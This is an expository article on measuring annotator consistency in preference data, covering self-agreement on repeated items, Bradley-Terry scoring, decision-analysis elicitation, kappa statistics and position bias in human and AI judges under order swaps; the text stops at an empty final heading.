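# Checking annotators against themselves: consistency tests and cross-method checks in preference data

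## Preference annotation and how decision analysts check answers

Preference annotation means collecting people's judgments about which of two items is better. AI developers use it mainly for language models, the programs that write chatbots' text. An annotator, who may be a hired crowd worker or an ordinary user, reads a request and two responses to it and picks the better response. The developers then train or test models on these choices. Most projects show an annotator each pair only once, so nobody learns whether that person would make the same choice again.

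Decision analysis is a discipline that helps people think through hard choices. Since at least the 1970s, analysts have measured one person's preferences at a time, asking overlapping questions and looking for answers that contradict each other. These checks only partly carry over to annotation, because developers usually can't talk to annotators the way an analyst can talk to the person answering.

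### An annotation task

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers at Cambridge, Stanford and three other universities hired people through Prolific, a website for online studies, to judge answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One participant had asked when to set aside time for a presentation due the next afternoon. Response A proposed two work sessions that day, a run-through in the evening and a short buffer the next morning. Response B came from the same model, this time with nine notes about the participant. One note gave noon as the participant's most productive time, and Response B scheduled the main session from 12 to 2.

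The participant saw the two responses side by side and had five options: A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better, B much better. The participant chose "A much better" and left the explanation box empty, so the dataset records "a_much" without a reason. Perhaps the participant found the notes intrusive, liked A's layout, or skimmed.

The options differ from project to project. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, gave annotators six graded choices, from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), plus an option for pairs in which neither response was good. They left out a tie option to make annotators look harder at small differences, and instructed those who saw no other difference between two responses to choose the shorter one. Leaving out ties affects any later consistency check, because a near-tie (a pair that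 the annotator finds almost equally good) that could have been recorded as a tie is instead recorded as a slight preference, which may well reverse the next time the annotator judges the pair.

### From answers to scores

Many developers use the answers to train a reward model, which scores each response, and then train a language model to write responses that score highly. In direct preference optimization, developers instead train the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model, so that the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Researchers also use pairs to evaluate reward models. RewardBench, the test that Wang and colleagues used, has 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A reward model passes a task if it scores the chosen response higher.

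The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

The chance that a person picks A depends only on the difference between the scores. With scores of 2 and 1, it is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. With equal scores it is 50%, and with a difference of 3 it is about 95%. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. At a difference of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty over all pairs. Wang and colleagues also tried multiplying the penalty by the strength of the preference, so that "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better".

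The formula has two consequences for consistency. First, score differences add up, so if A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 1 higher than C, A must score 2 higher than C, which means a probability of about 88% that A is preferred to C. No set of scores can fit a person who consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Second, the scores don't distinguish annotators who waver from annotators who disagree with each other. If 73% of the answers on a pair favour A, the reward model comes out the same, with a score difference of 1, whether every annotator picks A 73% of the time or 73% of annotators always pick A and the rest always pick B.

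### Facilitated elicitation

Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, divided decision analysis into four steps: structure the problem, quantify the uncertainties, quantify the decision maker's preferences, and evaluate the alternatives. He thought the third step was the weakest when a decision has several objectives. This step produces a utility function, a formula that gives higher numbers to outcomes the person likes more. When outcomes are uncertain, analysts rank the options by their average utility. Raiffa and Keeney (1975), in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, covered the subject at book length.

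One of Keeney's cases was the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. Doctors could ask for blood that the hospital didn't have, or blood could pass its legal age limit unused. Keeney wanted to know how she weighed shortages against waste. The figures below are invented to show how such an interview runs.

The analyst starts with a policy under which 2% of the blood that doctors request is missing and 10% of the stock expires. The analyst asks the nurse how low expiry would have to fall, if shortages rose to 4%, for her to find the new policy exactly as good. She says 6%. The analyst then asks the same question for a further rise in shortages to 5%, and she says 3%.

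Her answers so far imply that three policies are equally good: 2% shortage with 10% expiry, 4% with 6%, and 5% with 3%. The analyst checks this by asking her to choose between the first and the third, which she has not yet compared directly. She immediately picks the first. The analyst then lays the three policies side by side and points out that her answers contradict each other.

The nurse thinks it over and says she hadn't considered that surgeons would start to postpone operations at 5%. Expiry would have to fall to 1% to make up for that. The analyst replaces the old answer and asks her to make the direct choice again with the new figure. This continues until her answers are consistent and she is content with what they imply.

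Keeney's survey recommends that the analyst verify the assumptions behind the formula with the decision maker and check the individual answers for internal consistency. One such assumption is that a nurse's attitude to risky blood shortages does not depend on how much blood expires. Keeney thought the real assessment with the nurse went smoothly, although the nurse had a liberal arts degree and no scientific training. *Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs* (Keeney, 1975) presents another assessment interview as a dialogue, with comments on why he asked various questions. It covered eleven measures of energy policy, including deaths, radioactive waste and electricity generated.

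A tougher check compares the finished formula with new choices. In an experiment described in Keeney's survey, Yntema and Klem built a utility function for each of twenty US Air Force pilots, covering how safe a landing would be given the cloud ceiling, the visibility and the fuel left at touchdown. Each pilot then chose between the two situations in forty pairs, and the researchers compared those choices with the ones the pilot's function implied. They found the results satisfactory. Measuring the same preference by two methods to see whether the results match is called triangulation.

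One worry is that an analyst who keeps pointing out contradictions will eventually get consistent answers, whether or not the person had a preference to begin with. Some decision analysts accept that the interview partly creates the preference. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a process in which people practise quantitative judgments on unrelated tasks, then on a familiar decision, before making the real one. Two managers of oyster habitats went through it, and their final weights appeared free of the prominence effect, a bias toward giving too much weight to whichever attribute seems most important. Two people are a very small sample, but the process is designed on the assumption that untrained first answers should not be kept as final.

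### A contradiction without a conversation

When the nurse contradicts herself, the analyst can ask her why. She may have misheard the question, had almost no preference between the two policies, made up an answer on the spot because she had never thought about the matter, or changed her mind since the earlier question. A short conversation will often identify the cause, and each cause calls for a different fix.

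In an annotation dataset, a changed answer appears only as a pair of codes, such as "a_much" one day and "b_slightly" another. Such pairs are rare because they require asking an annotator the same question twice. The memory study repeated comparisons with ten participants after three days, and they preferred the same response as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The study did not ask them about the comparisons where their answers changed.

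Written reasons help less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues required a justification with every preference, and some annotators wrote that both responses were equally good, a judgment the form gave them no other way to record. A decision analyst would have followed up on those answers, but the researchers needed justifications in a uniform format and dropped the 7.6% that didn't state which response was better.

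Time explains part of the difference, since an analyst may spend hours with one person, while an annotation project needs thousands of judgments. The purpose also differs. Buehring, Foell and Keeney (1976), in *Energy/Environment Management*, quantified preferences to help a decision maker evaluate policies and to show where several decision makers agreed or disagreed. Decision makers have a stake in finding their own mistakes, whereas paid annotators judging strangers' prompts have little reason to care whether their answers are consistent from one day to the next.

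### Agreement with others and agreement with oneself

Annotation projects routinely check whether different annotators agree with each other. The common assumption, according to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), is that data are reliable when several annotators assign the same labels. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes a common procedure in which everyone annotates the same batch, the researchers compute the agreement, and each annotator may then label different items, which saves time and money.

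For two annotators the standard statistic is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two annotators each pick the left-hand response half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, so if they actually agree on 75%, kappa is 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two annotators, ordered scales and incomplete data. On the raw preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference, a version of kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements was 0.489.

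*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* lists ambiguous tasks, multiple valid interpretations and inconsistent annotators as possible causes of low agreement, and no statistic computed across people can separate them. Suppose two annotators hold the same view of every pair, but each slips at random on one pair in ten. They agree when both answer as intended or both slip, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82% of the time. Two annotators who never slip but have opposite tastes on 18% of pairs also agree 82% of the time. Asking the same people again distinguishes the two cases. The annotators who slip will match their own earlier answers 82% of the time, while those with different tastes will match theirs every time.

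Self-agreement is the share of repeated items on which an annotator gives the same answer both times. It can be high even when agreement between annotators is low. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.606 for similarity of form but only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. Yet when annotators rated pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, the researchers found that each annotator's ratings were highly stable. These were similarity ratings, not preferences, but the pattern suggests that much of the disagreement came from annotators consistently reading the texts differently from one another.

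In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. A study of one person can't estimate how common this problem is, but it does show that someone can be consistent on one part of a task and inconsistent on another. A single self-agreement figure may hide these differences.

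### Reliability and validity

An answer is reliable if the same person gives it again when asked the same question. Some researchers use the word differently. In *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of emotion labels for texts in 28 languages, reliability means that the combined label stays the same when a different random half of the annotators supplies it. This kind of reliability tends to rise as a project adds annotators, even if each of them answers inconsistently. An answer is valid if it is about what the question is meant to measure, so a reliable answer can still be invalid.

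An annotator who always picks the longer response will pass every consistency test, even when that response is worse. One example in the guidelines of Wang and colleagues asks for four ways to increase oxygen emissions, with lower-case letters as item markers. Response 1 complies. Response 2 is longer, uses capitals and includes the claim that exercise increases oxygen emissions. The guidelines rank instruction following first and correctness second, well above style, and rate Response 1 much better. The annotator picks Response 2, and will pick it again next month, with the responses in either order. The annotator will also never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because lengths form a single ranking.

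In practice, an AI judge, a language model that does the annotator's job, can also be fairly consistent while mostly tracking something other than the user's preference. The memory study asked GPT-5.2 to predict which response each user had preferred, and ran every pair in both orders. The verdict was the same both times on 77.7% of pairs. On those pairs, it matched the user's choice only 60.2% of the time, compared with 51.8% for always naming the more common choice.

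The standard for a correct answer depends on the question. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the standard is the guidelines, so an annotator can be wrong. In the memory study, it is what the participant would rather receive, and nobody else can overrule that. Participants could still answer incorrectly, for instance by judging which response was more personal instead of which they preferred. Consistency matters in both settings because contradictory answers to the same question can't both be correct, unless the person's preference changed in between.

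The simplest check is to show an annotator the same pair twice and compare the answers. Swapping the positions of the two responses the second time can reveal a habit of favouring one position, such as the left. Checking for cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) requires no repeated pairs, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposed it as a test of one annotator's stability. If people say how many times better one item is than another, their answers should multiply: if A is twice as good as B, and B is three times as good as C, then A should be six times as good as C. A consistency ratio measures how far their answers depart from this rule, relative to random answers. Decision analysts can also measure the same preference with two different questions about gambles, one for a certainty equivalent and one for a probability equivalent, and compare the results. Similarly,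 annotation projects can ask for a rating of each response as well as a choice between them, and compare the two. Catch items, which have an obvious answer, help identify annotators who aren't reading.

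## Repeated items

If an annotator gives the same answer to 45 of 60 repeated questions, self-agreement is 75%. Whether that is good depends partly on how many answers would have matched by chance.

In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), an annotator marked errors in 90 Italian descriptions of video clips and later marked the same descriptions again. The reported figures imply that the annotator used the "missing name" tag on 12 descriptions the first time and 14 the second time, with only 4 in common. Because most descriptions went untagged both times, the two passes matched on 72 of the 90, or 80%. If the same numbers of tags had been assigned at random, the passes would have matched on about 75%.

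Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with one person's two passes treated as two annotators. Here it is (0.800 − 0.753) / (1 − 0.753) = 0.19. It was 0.66 for the tag marking English-sounding phrasing, so the annotator was much more consistent about that kind of error.

For pairwise choices with no tie option, kappa is 2 × self-agreement − 1 if the annotator picks each side about half the time.

### Agreement when the annotator is unsure

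Careful annotators change their answers too. Suppose an annotator picks response A with probability p every time the pair comes up, and the second choice doesn't depend on the first. The annotator picks A twice with probability p² and B twice with probability (1 − p)², so

self-agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

| Chance of picking A | Self-agreement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 58% |
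| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 98% |

Annotators agree with themselves less often than they pick their usual answer, because either of the two answers can be the unusual one. Someone who favours A four times out of five gives two different answers on about a third of repeats. The Bradley-Terry model gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance of being preferred when the score difference is 1. If that figure described how consistently one person chooses, their self-agreement would be only 61%.

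In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response on 68% of the 75 pairs. This formula gives the same rate if they favoured one response with 80% probability on every pair. Other explanations fit equally well. For example, participants would also match 68% of the time if they had a firm preference on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the remaining 64% (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68). A single repeat can't distinguish these cases, since each pair produces only a match or a mismatch.

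When participants had first said "much better", they chose the same side again on 34 of 46 pairs (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had first said "slightly better". One would expect this difference if "slightly better" often marks a near-tie. The researchers concluded that the slight preferences were too inconsistent to use, and kept only the strong ones for training and testing their reward model. This left 291 of the 673 pairs on which participants had stated a preference.

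That is a large cut to base on 29 repeats. The 95% confidence interval around 58.6% runs from about 41% to 75%, so it includes both chance agreement and the 73.9% found for strong preferences. The uncertainty is probably larger still, because the repeats came from only ten people and one inconsistent participant could account for several mismatches.

### Choosing and hiding the repeats

An annotator who remembers the first answer may simply give it again. If this happens on a share m of the repeats, self-agreement becomes

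m + (1 − m) × (p² + (1 − p)²).

With p at 80%, an annotator who remembers half of their earlier answers appears to agree with themselves 84% of the time instead of 68%. Longer gaps between repeats reduce this problem but give people more time to change their minds, so a mismatch after three months is more likely to reflect a changed opinion than a mismatch after ten minutes.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, eight annotators rated pairs for similarity, and each saw three of their own pairs again in the same round, at least 12 items later. The two rounds had about 40 items each and took about an hour in total, so a repeat could come less than ten minutes after the original. On a five-point scale, the annotators gave the same rating on 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point.

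These results look much better than those of the memory study, but the two aren't directly comparable. The memory study counted only whether a preference stayed on the same side, and a one-point change on a similarity scale has no equivalent there. Memory may also have helped more over ten minutes than over three days. With so few repeats, the 95% interval around 19 of 24 runs from about 60% to 91%.

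Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues hid their repeats more thoroughly in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026). Two of the researchers labeled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers, mainly as annoying or legitimate. In each batch, 40 items from early in an annotator's sequence reappeared later under new identifiers, mixed in with items the annotator hadn't seen. Single sentences containing a common phrase are also hard to remember, unlike a response to one's own question. One annotator gave the same label on 76% of the repeats and the other on 84%. On a later set of items, both repeated their own labels 80% of the time.

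Kappa between the two annotators was only 0.18, although they agreed on 73.6% of the 1,000 items, which seems close to their agreement with themselves. Both labeled most uses legitimate, so many matches were due to chance. A kappa of 0.18 implies chance agreement of about 68%. If chance agreement was similar for the repeats, the annotators' kappas with themselves were roughly 0.25 and 0.5. Both are higher than 0.18, which supports Zamaraeva and colleagues' view that the disagreement came more from differences in taste than from noise, although the first annotator's 0.25 is not much higher.

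That annotator also labeled a third set with ten hidden repeats and gave the same label both times on all ten. Someone with a true self-agreement of 75% would do this about one time in eighteen, so the perfect score doesn't show that the annotator had become more consistent.

A project also has to decide which items to repeat. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators re-rated the subjectivity of 250 texts. The researchers had chosen many of these texts because the annotators' first ratings differed widely, in some cases by more than 50 points. Each annotator's second ratings correlated only moderately with their first, and the ratings changed most where the two had originally disagreed most. The selection alone would produce some of this effect. When two people differ by 50 points, there is a good chance that at least one of them gave a rating that was unusual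 for them, and that person's next rating is likely to be less extreme. Repeating disputed items is a sensible way to improve their labels, but estimating an annotator's overall consistency requires a random sample.

### Estimating effort from self-agreement

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, turned repeated items into a method for monitoring paid annotators. In their model, an annotator treats a share of the items carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. Call this share effort. On the coin-toss items, two answers match half the time. On the careful items, they match with probability 1 − d/2, where d measures how much the annotator disagrees with themselves even under full effort. Adding the two parts gives

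self-agreement = effort × (1 − d/2) + (1 − effort) × 1/2 = 1/2 + effort × (1 − d)/2.

Suppose a company wants annotators to be careful on 95% of items and would penalise anyone who is careful on only 80%. With d = 0.1, careful answers differ on 5% of repeats. Expected self-agreement is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 92.75% for an annotator who is careful on 95% of items, and 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.45 = 86% for one who is careful on 80%.

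A few dozen repeats can't reliably separate the two. With 40 repeats, the better annotator would match on 37.1 on average and the worse one on 34.4. If the company requires at least 36 matches, it will wrongly fail the better annotator about 16% of the time and wrongly pass the worse one about 32% of the time. Around 220 repeats, with a pass mark of 90%, would bring both error rates down to about 5%. About 130 are enough if error rates of 10% are acceptable. For an annotator who judges 1,000 pairs a week, 220 repeats would add 22% to a week's work.

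Self-agreement can't separate low effort from high d, because it depends only on the product effort × (1 − d). A result of 86% could come from an annotator with 80% effort and d = 0.1, or from one with full effort and d = 0.28. The second annotator isn't careless and may have been given more near-ties. The company has to know d to estimate effort. Liu and colleagues assumed values for it, using 0.02 in their main calculations on pay.

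The memory study suggests that d can be far higher. If its participants were fully careful, their self-agreement of 68% means that d was 0.64. At that level, effort of 95% and 80% would produce self-agreement of 67.1% and 64.4%, and telling them apart with 5% error rates would take more than 3,000 repeats. A d of 0.64 is likely too high for most projects, because people may be unusually likely to change their answers about their own questions after three days, and some participants were probably careless. But the method becomes much less useful as d rises, and d is likely highest on subjective comparisons, where companies have the fewest alternatives.

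### Comparison with expert checking

The usual alternative is to have an expert judge a sample of the annotator's pairs and measure how often the two agree. This works poorly when reasonable people differ. Liu and colleagues showed that the rate of agreement is 1/2 + c × effort/2, where c is high only if both the annotator and the expert have clear preferences and usually prefer the same response. If each has a 70% chance of favouring the same response, c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. A fully careful annotator would then agree with the expert on 58% of pairs, and an annotator with 80% effort on 56.4%. Repeated items are more informative whenever 1 − d is greater than c.

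Liu and colleagues also calculated the smallest error that any form of expert checking could achieve, using preference probabilities from four datasets. On PKU, Helpsteer and Ultra, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 samples per annotator to reduce the errors to a reasonable level. On Skywork, where most pairs have a clear winner, far fewer would be enough. These figures are optimistic because they assume the expert knows the true share of people who prefer each response. Liu and colleagues note that a company able to pay experts for this many inspections could hire them to do the annotation instead.

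A similar comparison, between full effort and 80% effort, takes about 110 repeats for 5% errors when d = 0.1. That is near the bottom of the range for expert checks, so the main saving is not having to pay experts. Expert checks can also reveal problems that repeats cannot, such as an annotator who consistently prefers wrong answers.

A company can use the same monitoring results to set pay. A bonus contract pays the annotator a fixed bonus if enough repeats match, while a linear contract raises pay with the share that match. Liu and colleagues compared both with an ideal case in which the company can observe effort directly. For annotators who dislike risky pay, the company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the linear contract, where n is the number of repeats, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus contract. Quadrupling the repeats therefore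 cuts the loss to a quarter with linear pay and to slightly less than half with a bonus. The bonus contract improves more slowly partly because a bonus mostly motivates people who are close to the pass mark.

This result assumes that annotators who stop paying attention answer at random. An annotator paid for matching answers can more easily follow a simple rule, such as always picking the longer response, or the left-hand one if the repeats keep the same positions. Linking pay to self-agreement alone would reward both rules.

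### Repeated runs of AI judges

An AI judge can evaluate the same pair fifty times, and nothing carries over from one run to the next unless developers arrange it. The formula for independent choices therefore fits AI judges better than people, and researchers can estimate p for each pair directly.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges 50 times on each of 29 pairs of good responses. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was at its default of 1. On average, 13.6% of the runs departed from the judge's most common verdict on the pair. Self-agreement between two runs was lower than 86.4%, because either run can depart from the usual verdict. On a pair where 14% of runs depart from it, two runs differ 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of the time.

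Consistency also varied widely between pairs. Each judge gave the same verdict in every run on about a third of the pairs, but on 8 of the 29 pairs, more than a fifth of its runs went against the majority. The order of the responses varied at random between runs, so some of this variation is a position effect.

Repeated runs differed even at temperature 0, where a model should always produce its most probable output: 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's runs and 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's departed from the majority. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested this more strictly, using four judges at temperature 0, each with a fixed model version and a fixed order of responses. Each judge compared ten models' answers with a reference answer on the 500 prompts of the Arena-Hard test, and did so ten times.

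Two runs of the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave different verdicts 4.9% of the time. In 87.5% of comparisons, all ten runs gave the same verdict. On the rest, two runs differed about 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. Ayyagari treats these as probable close calls, though ambiguous prompts could also be responsible. The rate of disagreement between runs ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached 9.7% on a second test. A plausible cause of the disagreement is that servers process requests in changing batches, which alters how numbers are rounded and can change a close verdict, but Ayyagari did not test this.

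Over hundreds of prompts, much of the variation averages out. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the same models made up the top five in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less stable, and the models in its top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

Smaller open models can vary more. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports Krippendorff's alpha across three runs on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, with values from 0.265 for Llama 3.1 to 0.563 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs on 61.3% of the items. Two runs match more easily than three, but when the three aren't unanimous, at most one of the three pairs can match, so average agreement between two runs was at most 0.613 + 0.387/3, or 74%.

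Developers can reduce the variation by running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Using three runs raised this to about 90% and eleven to 95%, but the 15 least stable pairs needed 15 runs to reach 90%. Voting finds the judge's most frequent answer, which may still be wrong.

An AI judge can be more consistent than people. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each assessed the same 50 research papers twice. The model's two assessments matched more closely than the people's, though it may have had the same bias both times.

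A low temperature also makes stable verdicts harder to interpret. If a model gives one verdict a probability of 51% and the other 49%, it should produce the first every time at temperature 0, just as it would if the probabilities were 99% and 1%. At temperature 1, self-agreement would be about 50% in the first case and 98% in the second. Developers who want to find near-ties should therefore leave some randomness in the repeated runs, even if they use temperature 0 for the final verdicts.

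## Order swaps

Repeating a comparison with the two responses swapped catches annotators who always pick the left-hand response, which a repeat in the same order can't do. After the swap, these annotators contradict themselves every time.

Suppose an annotator picks response A when it is on the left, and later picks response B when the order is swapped. They chose the left slot both times, so their preference reversed. This could be a position effect, which is a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. It could also be a random flip, where the annotator found the pair close and might have changed their answer even if the order had stayed the same.

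One reversal isn't enough to distinguish noise from a preference for one slot, but over many pairs, random flips should favour the two slots about equally. If an annotator reverses on 40 of 100 pairs, noise is enough to explain 20 reversals toward the left slot and 20 toward the right, but not 38 toward the left and 2 toward the right.

### A bonus for the first slot

A small addition to the Bradley-Terry model shows how preference and position combine. Let d be A's score minus B's, and let b be a bonus for whichever response comes first. Then

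P(A, when A is first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + b)))

P(A, when A is second) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − b))).

A negative b means that the person or model favours the second slot. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this form for AI judges and proves that judgments in a single order can't separate d from b. If a judge picks A 73% of the time when A is first, A may be better by 1 point with no position effect, or A and B may be equally good with a bonus of 1 for the first slot. After a swap, A's share stays at 73% if A is better but falls to 27% if the judge was favouring the first slot.

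The next table gives the results for a bonus of 1. The last column averages over repeats in each of the two orders.

| Score difference | Picks A when A is first | Picks A when A is second | Reverses after a swap | Changes on a plain repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 61% | 39% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 13% | 12% |

The same bonus has a large effect on near-ties and hardly any on clear pairs, so a judge can look badly biased on one set of pairs and almost unbiased on another.

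### Why noise can't reverse more than half

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, derived a simple test for position effects. Assume first that there is no position effect, and that a judge picks its preferred response with probability p each time, independently. A swap then makes no difference, so the preference reverses as often as an answer changes on a plain repeat:

reversal rate = 2p(1 − p).

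This rate is 1 minus self-agreement and peaks at 50%, when p is one half. The limit also holds for a mixture of easy and hard pairs, since an average of rates of at most 50% is also at most 50%.

Now assume instead that the judge ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability q. The preference reverses whenever the judge picks the same slot twice:

reversal rate = q² + (1 − q)².

This is never below 50%, and it approaches 100% as the judge becomes more devoted to one slot.

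Awuni and colleagues had four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judge each other's responses to 194 prompts in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. Gemma's preference reversed on 78.8% of pairs. The second formula then gives a q of either 0.88 or 0.12. Because the four judges together leaned strongly toward the first slot, Awuni and colleagues concluded that Gemma picked it about 88% of the time. That estimate assumes Gemma always ignored the content, but it would be nearly the same, 89%, if Gemma had picked the first slot in both orders on 78.8% of pairs and judged the rest on their merits.

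Yi reversed on 53.4% of pairs, which corresponds to picking the first slot 63% of the time. Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%) stayed under the limit, so their reversal rates do not prove a position effect. A judge with no position effect and a p of 0.7 would reverse on 42% of pairs.

Together, the four judges picked the first response in 77.8% of all judgments. When a judge prefers the same response in both orders, it picks each slot once. With 55.4% of pairs reversing, the first slot's share therefore can't exceed 50% + 55.4%/2 = 77.7%, ignoring the few ties and rounding. The actual share is at this ceiling, so almost every reversal must have been toward the first slot, including those of Llama and Qwen. This rules out noise as the main cause for them too.

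The 50% limit applies to the expected rate, and small samples can exceed it by chance. An annotator who decides by coin toss on 20 swapped pairs will reverse on 12 or more about a quarter of the time. Awuni and colleagues had a much larger sample of 1,164 pairs per judge. The derivation also assumes independent answers, but a person may remember the earlier choice and repeat it, which would hide a position effect.

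### Position effects in people

There is much less evidence about people than about AI judges. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a swap experiment with 75 online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw one question, a reference answer and 15 pairs of model responses, and chose the more coherent response in each pair. Each pair appeared in both orders, so each worker made 30 choices, with no option for a tie. Workers were instructed to open System A's response first and System B's second.

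On average, workers picked the same slot both times on 20% of pairs. This figure covers only the slot they favoured more, and Koo and colleagues did not report the smaller share for the other slot. They concluded that people are biased too, though less than the models on average. Vicuna, an open model, picked the first slot both times on 32% of pairs and the second slot both times on 17%.

The 20% doesn't establish a position effect in people. Workers choosing at random would pick the first slot both times on about 25% of pairs and the second slot both times on another 25%. Workers who ignored position and picked their preferred response 72% of the time would do each on about 20% of pairs. If the unreported share was close to 20%, the result is noise, and if it was 5%, the workers clearly favored one slot. Each pair came up twice within 30 questions, so workers may also have remembered their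 earlier choices, which would have reduced both shares.

The similarity study described earlier also reversed the order of the responses, but it can't fill the gap because rating similarity doesn't involve choosing a winner, so the ratings can't show a preference for either slot.

In large preference datasets, responses in one position sometimes win more often, but without swaps it is hard to tell why. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Response 2 therefore won about 53% of the more than 7,000 tasks with an overall preference, a gap too large to be plausibly due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that the response annotators read last may have made a stronger impression.

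Nobody judged the same pairs in the opposite order, so the gap could reflect either a position effect or a difference in quality. Most of it came from slight preferences, where Response 2 led by 18.5% to 14.8%. A position effect should matter most on close pairs, but a small advantage in quality could also produce many slight preferences. In separate helpfulness ratings, annotators scored Response 2 higher in 39.3% of tasks and lower in 33.9%, but they gave these ratings during the same task, so the order may have influenced them too.

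A swap would have taken little extra work, because each task already went to three to five annotators. The company could have shown the responses in reverse order to a random half of them. If Response 2 led because its responses came from stronger models, those same responses would still have led after changing position.

### AI judges in 2023

Position effects in early AI judges were large. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the MT-Bench test, found a position bias of between 25% and 75% in GPT-4 and Claude. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the gap of 5.1 percentage points in their own data, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a gap in unswapped data reflects both position and response quality.

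Koo and colleagues found similar problems in the same year. GPT-4 chose the first slot in both orders on 17% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 6%. For ChatGPT, the shares were 38% and 3%. Some small open models barely responded to content. Baize, with 7 billion parameters, chose the second slot both times on 95% of pairs.

### AI judges in 2026

Recent studies disagree about whether the problem persists, partly because they define it differently. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench conversations in both orders and measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from one half. This measures directional bias, so reversals toward the first slot cancel out reversals toward the second.

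In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges pairs of responses with the same answer and the same advertisement, but with the advertisement at different points in the text. They counted every verdict that changed when the order of the responses was swapped, whichever slot it favoured. Zhang and colleagues had three judges compare summaries from the SummEval dataset, and counted how often each slot won when the verdict depended on the order.

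In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) also sent each original prompt a second time, unchanged. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on this plain repeat from the share that changed after the swap. A judge whose verdicts change equally often in both cases scores zero, however inconsistent it is.

| Source | Pairs | Measure | Result |
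|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench answers | Distance of first slot's win share from 0.5 | 0.002 to 0.192 across 21 judges |
| Ai and colleagues | Same answer, advertisement in a different place | Verdicts that don't carry over after a swap | Mean of 31.4% across eight judges, lowest 24.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SummEval summaries | Slot favoured when the verdict depends on order | Claude Haiku 4.5: second slot 794 times, first slot once |
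| Lukassen and colleagues | Chosen and rejected responses from training datasets | Changes after a swap minus changes on a repeat | At most 6 per 100 for five judges from 2026 |

### Why the results differ

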